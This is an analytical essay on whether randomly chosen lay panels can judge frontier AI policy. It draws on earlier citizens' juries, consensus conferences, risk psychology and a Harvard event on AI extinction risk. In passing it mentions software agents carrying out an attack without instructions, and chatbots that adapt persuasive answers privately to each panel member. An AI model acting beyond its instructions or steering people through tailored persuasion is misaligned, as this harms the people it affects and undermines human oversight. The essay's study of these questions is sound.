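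Track records and interests are probably the most useful of the five for an AI panel, but even together they may not settle the dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that lay people have little hope of settling a technical question for themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified belief.

However, a panel doesn't have to decide who is right if some policy makes sense on either view. Members might conclude that outside inspection of new models is worthwhile even if Lund is right, but that a ten-year ban on training them is worthwhile only if Ruiz is.

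### What the Scottish juries asked

In the winter of 2013–14, three citizens' juries with 47 members in total discussed wind farms in the Scottish towns of Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy. On the first Saturday, each jury heard background from a supposedly neutral witness, then arguments from two witnesses for wind farms and two against. On a second Saturday two or three weeks later, the jurors drafted principles for deciding about wind farms. Researchers interviewed the seven witnesses and analysed transcripts of the second day.

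The jurors evidently did not need to be taught to look for interests. All three juries asked the witnesses who benefits from wind power and who makes the decisions. Jurors in Coldstream wanted to know who had supported the evidence. Jurors also questioned whether the neutral witness was neutral.

The jurors treated economic evidence very differently from evidence on health and the environment. On economics, they debated the figures and compared them with their own lives. A juror in Helensburgh proposed itemised electricity bills so that households could see what wind power cost and saved them. In Aberfeldy, a juror argued that if 82% of the town opposed a wind farm, their opinion should matter more than the money it would earn. On health and the environment, jurors mostly asked for clear, unbiased facts. The researchers concluded that they were accepting expertise instead of questioning it.

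The researchers' criticism seems a little harsh. When one Aberfeldy group tried to decide whether wind farms harm their neighbours' health, a juror suggested "not proven", formerly a verdict in Scottish criminal courts alongside guilty and not guilty. That is a sensible response to conflicting claims and little good evidence. But the researchers have a point about the jurors who seemed to hope that better facts would spare them the work of interpretation. A few others rejected the evidence because they had always opposed wind farms, which is no better.

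The researchers offer several possible reasons for the difference. The jurors had heard less about health and the environment than about economics, and they may have felt more confident about subjects they knew from experience. If experience was the main reason, an AI panel would probably question what experts told it about jobs and defer to them on loss of control, where experts have the least evidence.

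Four of the seven witnesses doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time, and one thought they had learned nothing. But the witnesses were not impartial. They considered their own evidence reputable and complained that the other side's was misleading, and several showed no sign of recognising that they might be biased too.

The organisers gave jurors no practice in judging evidence before the witnesses spoke, and the researchers recommended an opening session for this. Oregon's citizen panels on ballot measures begin with an exercise in weighing competing arguments. An AI panel could spend its first morning applying Goldman's five kinds of evidence to an old dispute whose outcome is known, before meeting anyone like Ruiz or Lund.

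### How far experts steered the Irish assembly

*Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* analyses a much larger body of speech, more than 380,000 words from recordings of the Irish assembly, including 64 expert presentations and 24 question sessions on abortion, ageing, climate change and referendums. The researchers used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each session concerned a subject such as energy or pensions. The subjects that experts emphasised came up more in the question session that followed, especially when an expert kept to a single subject, but in most cases the experts did not completely dominate the session.

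This is good evidence that experts influence the agenda, but weaker evidence about whether members believed them. A topic model can't distinguish a member who accepts a claim about energy from one who attacks it. The members' table discussions were private, so the study uses the question sessions instead. In the four sessions the researchers checked by hand, 50 questions and 69 answers took up 18,500 words. Experts probably spoke many of those words, and their answers would naturally overlap with their own presentations.

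Members also reacted less strongly to female experts than to male ones, which suggests that they were not responding only to the quality of the testimony. The Scottish juries had no female witnesses, although the organisers had invited several women.

On climate change, the assembly's 99 members heard 21 speakers and received over 1,200 written submissions. They made 13 recommendations, each supported by at least 80% of those voting. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* cites Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020), who found that members were more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it.

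If several experts had each studied a carbon tax and independently decided that it would work, their agreement was a good reason for members to recommend it. If they had all taken the idea from the same report, members should have counted their agreement as one opinion. Members may also have recommended the proposals they heard most often simply because they remembered them best.

### Following experts and still judging

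One critic expects that 100 randomly chosen people, after several months of reading about AI and talking to experts, would largely defer to the policymakers, academics and other experts who have examined the subject. According to the critic, most of those experts already want development to continue at about its current rate, or slightly more slowly, with more regulation of familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. The critic expects the group to reach the same view, with a significant minority wanting to stay ahead of China.

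The Irish evidence makes it likely that participants would defer to experts to some extent, but anything beyond that is guesswork. Mainstream opinion can also change, and may have begun to in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the pace of AI development should slow.

Defenders of assemblies can reply that deference is often competent. People who follow their doctor's advice usually do better than people who don't. The important question is whether a panel would notice bad advice, and its rate of agreement with experts doesn't show this. Suppose three in four of the recommendations that experts make to panels are sound. A gullible panel endorses 90% of them, sound or not, so its endorsement is worthless as a check. A more careful panel endorses 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. About 82% of the recommendations it endorses are sound, a useful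 improvement on 75%. But it agrees with the experts more than four times in five, so an observer who only counted agreements could easily mistake it for the gullible panel.

Researchers could test whether participants weigh expert testimony by running several panels on the same subject and giving one of them a recommendation based on an overstated claim. If that panel endorsed the recommendation as readily as the others endorsed a sound one, its members were only following the experts. The organisers would have to correct the claim before the panel wrote its report.

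Deference is also much easier to defend on facts than on policy. Accepting Lund's estimate that loss of control is very unlikely gives members no reason to accept his view of how much risk is worth taking, which they are supposed to judge for themselves. The critic's prediction is about the pace of AI development, which depends on both the likelihood of harm and how much risk is worth taking. A panel that adopted the experts' preferred pace just because most experts preferred it would have failed at the task it was best suited to.

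### Who writes the briefing

Even a panel that defers sensibly depends on whoever decides which expert views count as mainstream. In AI, much of the expertise is inside the laboratories whose conduct the panel is judging. Frazier's proposed council of randomly chosen Americans, who would study AI for three months before choosing constitutions for it, shows how easily the laboratories' expertise could influence a panel. Yet he wants the council because a few private companies now decide how the most powerful models behave.

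In Frazier's sketch, only models that followed one of the chosen constitutions would qualify for federal contracts. Experts in government and industry would compile the members' training materials, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably be central to compiling and checking them. Laboratories could submit constitutions, as could research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. A company could therefore help compile the training materials, submit one of the constitutions and then bid for the contracts.

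The materials could mislead members even if every sentence were true. If the people who train models on constitutions wrote the chapter about constitutions, for example, they might explain accurately how closely today's models follow them but barely mention whether a far more capable model would. Members would then compare the candidates carefully without asking whether a written constitution was enough protection. Three months of study would make them better informed, but could also make them more confident in an assumption that nobody had pointed out.

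The government centre might catch this, but it would also have to analyse the submitted constitutions. If AI's abilities outgrew the chosen ones, it could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Members would be relying on one body for education, analysis and warnings. Frazier offers the proposal as a sketch and expects the details to need work, so these problems are not enough to reject it.

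Excluding the companies altogether would be a mistake, because a panel needs information that only they have, such as unpublished test results and records of near misses. They could supply documents and answer questions while other people wrote the briefing. Ruiz and Lund could write the chapter on loss of control together and state where they disagree. If the organisers published the draft a month early, outsiders would have time to point out what it left out.

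Independent witnesses would still be hard to find. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and had to use a member of their own oversight board as one of them. Nobody paid the witnesses for their time, and one complained that industry could produce slick presentations that voluntary groups couldn't match. That gap would be much wider on AI. A flat public fee for every witness seems a smaller risk than hearing mostly from people whose employers pay them to attend, although five of the seven thought paying witnesses was inappropriate or unnecessary, and one feared it would compromise them.

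Members could also choose some witnesses themselves. At first they may not know whom to ask, or may pick people who already agree with them. In one project on nuclear policy, members spent the first day hearing witnesses the organisers had chosen, then selected others from a list. This approach would suit a three-month programme, which has time to act on members' requests.

### Asking a chatbot instead

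The economist Lionel Page argues in *Power to the laypeople!* (2026) that AI will soon make people much less dependent on experts. He thinks experts have "intellectual market power" when their audience can't easily check their claims, just as a firm has market power when customers can't easily compare its products. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who confidently promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 in 2020. One of Raoult's studies had 80 treated patients and no control group, and a journal later retracted another. When Page asked ChatGPT a neutral question about the drug, it answered clearly in plain English.

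This would have helped lay people in 2020, but by 2026 a chatbot could draw on six years of evidence about hydroxychloroquine. A fairer test would be March 2020, when there was hardly any evidence, and loss of control over AI is much closer to that situation. A chatbot can tell a panel what Ruiz and Lund think and why, but it has no equivalent of a clinical trial to show which of them is right.

Page concedes that chatbots are not politically neutral and can lean left on economics and liberal on culture. He attributes this partly to the text they learn from and partly to the further training companies give them. On frontier AI, the companies also have a direct stake in the answers. A member who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model is consulting OpenAI's own product. Asking Claude as well would help less than it seems to, since Anthropic is in the same business.

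If every member consulted the same chatbot, its mistakes would push the whole panel in one direction, as a bad briefing does. A persuasive chatbot would make this worse. When a human witness exaggerates, a rival can object in front of everyone, but a chatbot answers each member privately and can adapt its argument to that member's doubts. Members' confidence in its answers would not indicate whether those answers were accurate.

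Chatbots are safer for narrower jobs whose results members can check. They can explain a term, draft hard questions for Lund, or search for what he predicted in 2023. Such searches would make the kind of evidence Goldman considers best much easier to collect, if somebody checked each quotation against the original. The Scottish juries had two human "information officers", who answered questions using only the jurors' handbook and what witnesses had presented. The researchers found them useful but noted that they could have influenced the discussion. Organisers could similarly restrict a chatbot to the briefing and the testimony, publish a log of its answers, and let Ruiz and Lund correct any errors at the next session.

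## How lay panels on earlier technologies performed

Small panels of lay people questioned experts about gene technology, food irradiation and human enhancement long before anyone proposed a citizens' assembly on frontier AI. Enough time has passed to compare some of their conclusions with later events. Such a panel can be judged by whether the experts thought it understood the subject, whether it noticed anything they had missed, and whether its conclusions still look sensible. There is less evidence on all three than the panels' reputation suggests, because evaluators have often paid more attention to whether politicians listened.

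### The Danish method

In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began bringing medical experts together to settle disputes, starting with one about breast cancer screening. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) describes how Denmark borrowed the format and replaced the experts with lay people. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body founded in 1986 to assess new technologies, ran its first consensus conference in 1987.

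For each conference the Board appointed a steering committee, advertised for volunteers and chose 12 to 16 of them. Over two preparatory weekends a facilitator helped the panel write questions, which guided the choice of experts, and members had a say in whom the organisers invited. On the first day of the public conference the experts answered those questions, and on the second the panel cross-examined them as a group, so the experts could contradict one another. The panel then withdrew to write its report, often working until the early hours, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*. On the last morning members read the report aloud to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual mistakes but could not ask the panel to change its opinions. The Board then sent the report to parliament.

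The public reading is a safeguard that AI assemblies could copy with little effort. It would have given someone the chance to correct the Swiss assembly's mistake about digital signatures.

Denmark had held sixteen consensus conferences by 1998, but the Danish Board of Technology, which organised them, later lost its public funding. In November 2011 the Danish government planned to close the Board as part of the 2012 budget. The heads of similar bodies across Europe protested in an open letter to parliament from their network, EPTA (2011). According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a foundation that has to earn its own income replaced the Board on 20 June 2012. The foundation now operates as Democracy x. The budget cut is poor evidence about how well the panels judged technology, but it does show that a government can shut down a respected organiser of panels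 fairly easily, which matters if an AI assembly is supposed to be independent of governments.

### Gene technology and food

The 1987 panel discussed gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animals in its biotechnology research programme. Panels in 1989 considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and pests, and the mapping of the human genome. Supporters of the format credit the 1989 panels with a rule allowing irradiation only for dried spices and a law limiting employers' and insurers' use of genetic information.

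The irradiation decision looks cautious in hindsight. An international committee of experts had concluded in 1980 that irradiating food up to a fairly high dose posed no toxic hazard, and later research has mostly supported that conclusion. The panel was probably wrong if it objected because it thought irradiated food was dangerous, but the restriction was reasonable if members thought a country with good refrigerators had little to gain from irradiation. The European Union reached nearly the same position in 1999, when its common list of foods for irradiation contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. But politicians in other countries may have shared the panel's fears, so their agreement doesn't prove the panel right.

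The limits on genetic information have held up better. The United States passed a similar law in 2008, and geneticists have no special insight into what an insurer will do with a test result. The decision on animals is harder to judge. Genetically modified mice became a standard tool of medical research, so refusing to fund such work had a drawback, but some people think it worth accepting to avoid altering animals.

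A 1995 conference on gene therapy shows the risk of relying on experts outside their own field. The experts told the lay panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. European patent law did exclude methods of treatment, but it allowed patents on the substances used in them. The panel could easily have concluded from the experts' answer that patents would not affect the price of gene therapy. A patent lawyer cross-examining the experts would have helped the panel more than another geneticist.

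There is much less evidence about what the Danish experts thought of their panels. Guston notes that Simon Joss studied the effects of thirteen of the conferences on parliament and public debate, but not what panel members or experts had learned. Denmark is the format's most celebrated case, but mostly because of evidence that its conferences had influence.

Britain held its first consensus conference in November 1994, on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum and a public research council advertised for volunteers and picked 16 of the 400 who replied, according to The Independent. The panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer (Open University's *Consensus conferences*). Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994) reported predictions that the results would differ greatly from those of academic scrutiny.

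The panel planned to ask, among other things, why anyone needed the new technology. A scientist assessing whether a modified crop is safe has no reason to ask this, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to accept a small risk. In the end, the panel gave plant biotechnology qualified support and asked for clear labels on modified food.

The panel's conclusions about safety and labelling both look sound. Large scientific reviews have since found no good evidence that approved genetically modified foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Labelling also mattered more than the industry had expected. In 1996 American exporters began sending modified soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not choose between them. Within three years British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products. Consumer groups wanted labels too,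 so the panel doesn't deserve all the credit. But it judged the mood of shoppers better than the companies did, as one would expect of ordinary shoppers.

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares three conferences on food biotechnology, held in Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999. They are about as close to a repeated experiment as the record gets. If a panel's conclusions depended mainly on which dozen people were on it, the three panels should have disagreed widely, but all three wanted better labelling. However, European newspapers carried many alarmed reports about modified food that spring, and labelling is largely a question of whether people have a right to choose. The agreement therefore suggests that the panels had stable values, but it is weak evidence that they understood genetics.

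### The first American panel

In April 1997, after two preparatory weekends, fifteen people from the Boston area spent three days at Tufts University discussing "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy". Organisers phoned about 1,000 random numbers but found only nine of the fifteen that way, and recruited the others through posters and community groups. Sixteen experts spoke, seven of them from companies. Guston's students later interviewed 37 people, including fourteen of the fifteen panellists.

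Nine of the fourteen members said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications. One had learned what a cookie was (the small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer) and immediately connected it with privacy, five years before the European Union began regulating cookies. These self-reports have the same weakness as the Norwegian ratings of knowledge about AI, but the cookie example suggests that at least one member understood why a technical detail mattered.

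The experts and organisers were mostly impressed. Eleven of the 20 the students interviewed said they had learned something about citizen participation, often that ordinary people can make reasoned judgments, but only three had learned anything about telecommunications. One concluded that such panels "are nice but reveal no special insight". On this evidence, the panel understood the subject well enough to discuss it but added very little that specialists didn't already know.

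After listening to the speakers, a member of the steering committee decided that there was no evidence that computers in schools improved learning, and was disappointed when the panel "joined the rush to hardwire every school". Researchers later found that the federal subsidy for connecting American schools to the internet increased access but had no measurable effect on test scores. The committee member was right about the evidence, but the panel could still have been right to support the policy if it cared more about poor children having access to computers than about test scores. Guston suggests this explanation, and also that the panel may not have taken in the lack of evidence. The panel did not explain how it had weighed the evidence, so nobody can tell which explanation is correct. An AI panel could avoid this ambiguity by listing the main factual claims it accepted and rejected.

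Many speakers couldn't stay, so the panel also never questioned all the experts together, which is the part of the Danish method that best tests them. Sclove, one of the organisers, writes in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy* that this was an unfortunate omission, because joint questioning lets panel members play experts off against one another.

### Human enhancement and edited embryos

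The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI, because its subject was largely hypothetical. At six American universities, 74 people considered whether nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science should be used to enhance human abilities, for instance through brain implants. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports that participants read a briefing of about sixty pages, met for two weekends, and joined nine two-hour online sessions in between, some with experts. Each group then wrote a report.

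The organisers measured learning with six multiple-choice questions. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports that the average number of correct answers rose from 4.0 to 5.3. He also asked participants how sure they were of each answer and used this to score them from −6 to 12. A guess scored nothing, a confident mistake lost a point, and a very confident correct answer earned two points. The average score rose from 3.7 to 9.0.

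The second result looks much more impressive partly because it also reflects confidence. Even if all 1.3 extra correct answers had gone from confident mistakes to very confident correct answers, a gain of three points each, they would explain only 3.9 of the 5.2 points gained. Much of the rest probably came from people feeling surer of answers they already had right. This is still useful, since people are less likely to use a true fact if they doubt it. But there was no control group, and the quiz was fairly easy, as participants got two-thirds of the answers right before they met.

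The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, even though the share who thought most scientists were confident of this rose from 92% to 96%. This suggests that participants didn't simply adopt what they took to be the scientists' view. They also distinguished between types of implant. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%, while opposition to implants that send information directly between two people's brains rose from 30% to 51%.

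Cobb found, however, that knowledge scores did not explain participants' opinions or how those opinions changed. He suggests that the quiz tested facts with no logical bearing on the opinions. For example, one question asked what a "transhumanist" is, and knowing that hardly helps anyone decide whether to allow bionic eyes.

The briefing may have influenced participants more than the facts did. It included fictional scenes that scientists had checked for plausibility. In one, people with a brain chip gradually lose the ability to sleep unless they wear a magnetic cage around their heads. Afterwards, opposition to brain enhancements that deliver information during sleep rose from 27% to 40%. Participants may have been rejecting a side effect that a writer invented. An AI panel would have the same problem if its briefing illustrated loss of control with a story, because members would judge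 the story's details as well as the general risk.

It is too early to judge most of the forum's conclusions by what has happened since. Surgeons have put experimental brain implants into a small number of paralysed people, but no implant that makes healthy people cleverer is on sale. Five of the forum's six groups wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancement, which fits how the field has developed. Cobb points out that Americans polled without deliberating gave similar answers. The forum may therefore have been an expensive way to learn what people already thought.

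More recent panels have considered genome editing, which changes DNA at chosen places. In September 2022 a British citizens' jury met near Cambridge to discuss whether the law should ever allow doctors to edit human embryos to prevent serious genetic disease. A majority thought the government should consider changing the law in some circumstances. Every member had personal experience of a genetic condition, and a random draw would have included few such people. They knew better than most geneticists what living with such a disease is like. But they couldn't know from experience how often editing would damage an embryo, and they may have wanted a cure more than other people do. It is too early to know whether their judgment was sound.

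### Who says the panels succeeded

Critics can fairly object that much of the praise comes from people who organised the events. Hamlett and colleagues, who ran the 2008 forum, call its participants "thoughtful, committed, and well-informed". Philbrick and Barandiaran, who had been on the staff at the forum's Berkeley site, present it as a proof of concept in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2009). The Science Museum, which organised the British conference, published a book about the format edited by John Durant and Joss, who evaluated the conference. Einsiedel worked at the University of Calgary, which hosted the Canadian panel she compared with the others.

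Guston's study of the 1997 panel is the best answer to this objection. He wasn't on the steering committee, and he offered his graduate class as evaluators after an organiser told him there was no money for an evaluation. He also reported that the panel had no effect on policy. But most of the people his students interviewed had taken part, and many of the experts and organisers said the panel had confirmed what they already believed. Guston later directed the centre that ran the 2008 forum.

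Cobb's article deserves some trust because he had little reason to invent findings that reflect badly on a project he helped run. He reported that the 2008 forum's measure of learning failed to explain opinions, and he doubted that consensus conferences were better than cheaper methods. In his 2010 review of such events, *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End*, Scheufele also questions whether public meetings are the answer.

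Selection is another problem. About 350 people applied to the 2008 forum after seeing advertisements. Of those chosen, 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of the public, and only 9% were Republicans. The organisers rejected a few applicants with conflicts of interest, but the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, reported in *National citizens technology forum held on nanotechnology* that one of its senior associates had been selected.

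For a better test, researchers could remove the names from a panel's report and from reports on the same question by civil servants and by specialists, then ask outside experts to mark factual errors and useful points in each. This would show whether experts admire a panel's work or are just pleasantly surprised that lay people could do it at all.

### Influence is not competence

Most of the reasons the 1997 panel changed nothing had little to do with its members' abilities. No legislature or agency had asked for its advice. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the remaining decisions were about details. A severe snowstorm kept a New York Times reporter away. The 2008 forum had no formal link to policy makers either, and participants left feeling more competent but slightly less hopeful that people like them could affect what the government does.

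The panel was partly responsible for the failure in 1997. The organisers had briefed members on upcoming legislation, but the members chose to write about other things. Several people told Guston's students that the report was too broad to be useful. Five of the fourteen members were dissatisfied with it, and one complained that they had been "rushed in the end". Part of giving competent advice is choosing a question that somebody can act on, though organisers can do that for a panel.

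A panel's influence on policy is equally poor evidence of its competence. The Danish parliament might have restricted irradiation because the panel had argued well, or because the restriction was popular and cost little. A panel can also be right and still be ignored, as the British panel largely was on labelling until shoppers revolted. Evaluators who want to know whether lay people can judge AI should therefore look at what a panel understood and wrote before they look at how the government responded.

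### How frontier AI differs

Even a generous reading of these cases leaves a gap between them and frontier AI. Several differences make the precedent weaker:

- Most of the earlier panel members had volunteered, usually after seeing an advertisement. A lottery with good pay would reach people who are less keen and perhaps less confident, so the record may overstate how well they would do.
- Parliament could have reversed its decision on irradiated food a year later if the panel had been wrong. A panel that wrongly accepted a risk of permanently losing control of AI might get no second chance.
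- Food scientists had decades of feeding studies to show the panels. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems far more capable than today's, and the 2008 forum, which came closest to that situation, is the one whose conclusions are hardest to check.
- In 1997 a panel could get a reasonable account of the internet from universities and government. Much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them.
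- Denmark could keep irradiated food out of Danish shops by itself. A panel in one country that wanted to slow AI would also have to judge how companies and governments elsewhere would respond.

It is less clear whether familiarity with a technology helps or hinders deliberation. Before the 2008 forum, 58% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Cobb thinks this may be why discussion didn't push the groups towards extremes, and he warns that more contentious subjects could turn out differently. AI is already contentious, and many members of an AI panel would arrive worried about their jobs. But they would also have used chatbots, which would give them direct experience that nobody had with brain chips.

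Disagreement among experts also weakens the precedent, but it weakens the case for leaving the decision to experts as well. Scientists had a settled view on irradiation that a lay panel could get wrong, but they have no settled view on loss of control over AI. A government that preferred experts to a panel would therefore first have to choose which experts to believe.

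## How speculative harms fare in lay deliberation

Specialists who disagree about loss of control can draw on years of work with AI systems. Lay panel members have only a few days of testimony and whatever examples come to mind to help them judge a harm that nobody has experienced. Psychologists have found that people judge rare and frightening outcomes badly, whether or not AI is involved.

### Worst cases and small numbers

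In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. In the experiment he relies on most, people said what they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock, painful but not dangerous. The median offer to avoid losing the money rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%, while the median offer to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

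Extinction is much more frightening than a shock. A panel member who dreads a 1% chance of it about as much as a 10% chance will struggle with the earlier example of a one-year delay, where the decision could depend on whether the delay cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 or 0.05 percentage points.

People also handle small probabilities badly when they feel calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of the risks, and few people know what one in a million means in isolation. Comparing risks side by side doesn't fully solve this problem. In another study, people offered only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Many people seem to sort risks into safe and unsafe, ignoring those below some level and paying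 far too much to avoid those above it. A panel that did this could go from dismissing a danger to demanding almost any precaution after a small change in the estimated risk.

People tend to be similarly insensitive to the size of a harm. In an American survey from the early 1990s, one group offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, a second offered $78 to save 20,000, and a third offered $88 to save 200,000. In the delay example, the decision depended on whether a catastrophe killed 100 million people or eight billion, but a panel may be equally horrified by both.

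Organisers can reduce these errors with visual aids and comparisons with familiar risks. They could, for instance, show a grid of 10,000 squares with five coloured in, next to the yearly chance of dying in a car crash. Reassurance is less reliable. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a very unlikely risk made people more worried, even when the discussion was mostly apparently trustworthy assurances. If participants leave an event on AI catastrophe more worried than they arrived, the discussion itself may have caused some of the increase.

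People can be accused of neglecting a probability only if someone knows roughly what it is. Sunstein accepts that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. Nobody has a reliable figure for loss of control over AI, so a panel that chose strong precautions without settling on a number would not necessarily be guilty of probability neglect. It would be making a related mistake if it ignored the worst cases of the precautions, such as delayed cures.

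### If and then

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks some debates about the future are a mistake from the start. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who discussed nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, in terms of immortality and mind-reading machines. He noticed that their arguments tended to start with a mere possibility and end with a demand for immediate attention. For example, they might argue that if scientists could halt ageing, society must decide now who has a right to the treatment. This reasoning treats something improbable as inevitable. In extreme cases, people who doubted that such research would succeed were accused of complicity in murder.

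Nordmann objects that this kind of speculation is credulity presented as foresight. He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on an imaginary future is taken away from technologies that already exist. He distrusts graphs that extend past progress into the future. Moore's Law predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every couple of years. The forecast came roughly true partly because the industry used it as a plan, so it doesn't show that technology in general speeds up.

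An AI panel could easily fall into this pattern. Suppose the organisers ask whether governments should be allowed to shut down data centres if AI systems escape human control. Members might spend a weekend discussing police powers and compensation and go home assuming that an escape is coming, though nobody had asked them how likely it was. A simple remedy would be to ask them to discuss that likelihood first.

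The objection applies much less to the question of how fast companies should build more powerful models. In a footnote, Nordmann contrasts the claims he criticizes with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People who hear this ask whether the trend will continue and what could stop it, and both questions are about the present. The pace of AI development is also a question about the present, because companies are choosing it now.

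Nordmann's own examples also suggest that "remote" is a risky label. One was the proposal to change criminal law so that it could hold machines responsible if they became more autonomous. That sounded fanciful in 2007, but by 2026 people needed to know who answers for an attack that software agents carried out without instructions. Nobody has come close to immortality, another of his examples. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) wanted ethicists to avoid "speculative ethics", not to leave nanotechnology alone. A more serious reply to Nordmann is that a terrible outcome can deserve some attention even if it is unlikely. Since attention is scarce, a panel has reason to limit the time it spends on such outcomes, but not to exclude them.

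### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told an audience of about 180 at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the event affected the audience's opinions.

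Before and after the event, participants estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The researchers could match the two surveys for 89 of the 180 participants.

The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which is a rise from 50% to 70% when each range is replaced by its midpoint. The average, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. 61% of people did not change their answer. Among those who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. The table divides the audience by how much people said they had already heard about the arguments, and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

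| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which could be because they were learning or because newcomers are the easiest people to persuade, having the fewest objections ready. Kestin and Soares suggest that people were updating their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to feel more confident. But successful persuasion would also make people more confident, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

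Another result in the study helps a little. Before the event, people who had already heard the arguments gave similar estimates to those who hadn't. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones. If the event had simply taught newcomers what better-read people knew, the two groups' estimates should have ended up close together. The gap looks more like persuasion, or the passing effect of a vivid talk. However, the groups are small, and the better-read people had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they are an imperfect standard.

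The study can't settle the matter, because it had no control group and didn't test what people had learned. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after an hour on a subject that specialists find deeply uncertain, which isn't necessarily a good sign. Kestin's counterarguments made the discussion fairer, but no opposing expert was on stage to press them. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have felt expected to give a higher answer on the second survey after such a talk. The conditional estimate also isn't a forecast of what will happen, since governments or companies may intervene.

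Organisers could easily run a better version by dividing the audience by lot, having half hear Soares first and half hear a critic first, and asking everyone to write down the best argument against their own view. If the two halves reached similar estimates after hearing both speakers, and still held them three months later, learning would be a much more plausible explanation. The event lacked nearly everything that distinguishes a deliberative poll from a lecture, so it is better evidence of how a single persuasive expert can influence a panel than of how people deliberate.

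### What people worry about unprompted

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make ordinary Americans more likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

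Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, which AI's abilities might show if AI systems helped to build better ones. And they engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. These are established ideas in psychology, but the researchers admit they haven't tested whether these ideas explain reactions to AI. A simpler explanation might be that people don't see how a petition could prevent extinction, but can imagine a law that keeps chatbots away from children.

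The researchers work in advocacy and communications and want the public to demand protection from catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones. They presumably hoped the warnings about catastrophe would work, which makes their result a little more credible. However, forced choices only rank messages against each other, so someone could find all 18 alarming and still put extinction last. The test also measured what would move people to act. A message can be true without doing that, so the result is no evidence that people judge extinction risk badly.

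Surveys do help predict what a panel will discuss if nobody steers it. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. Around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI when asked, but AI came well below war, climate change and unemployment when people ranked problems without prompting. This may be why the Swiss assembly on AI, which had an open remit, wrote no proposal on uncontrollable AI.

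An organiser who wants a panel to discuss extinction therefore has to introduce the subject, and there is no neutral way to do so. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave respondents a long briefing with arguments on both sides. It described loss of control as one of several "long term or hypothetical" concerns, mentioned that some experts considered these exaggerated, and moved on to immediate problems such as biased decisions. This was accurate, but readers will probably conclude that loss of control is something to worry about later. Since all 1,202 respondents saw the same order, it is impossible to tell how much the order affected their answers.

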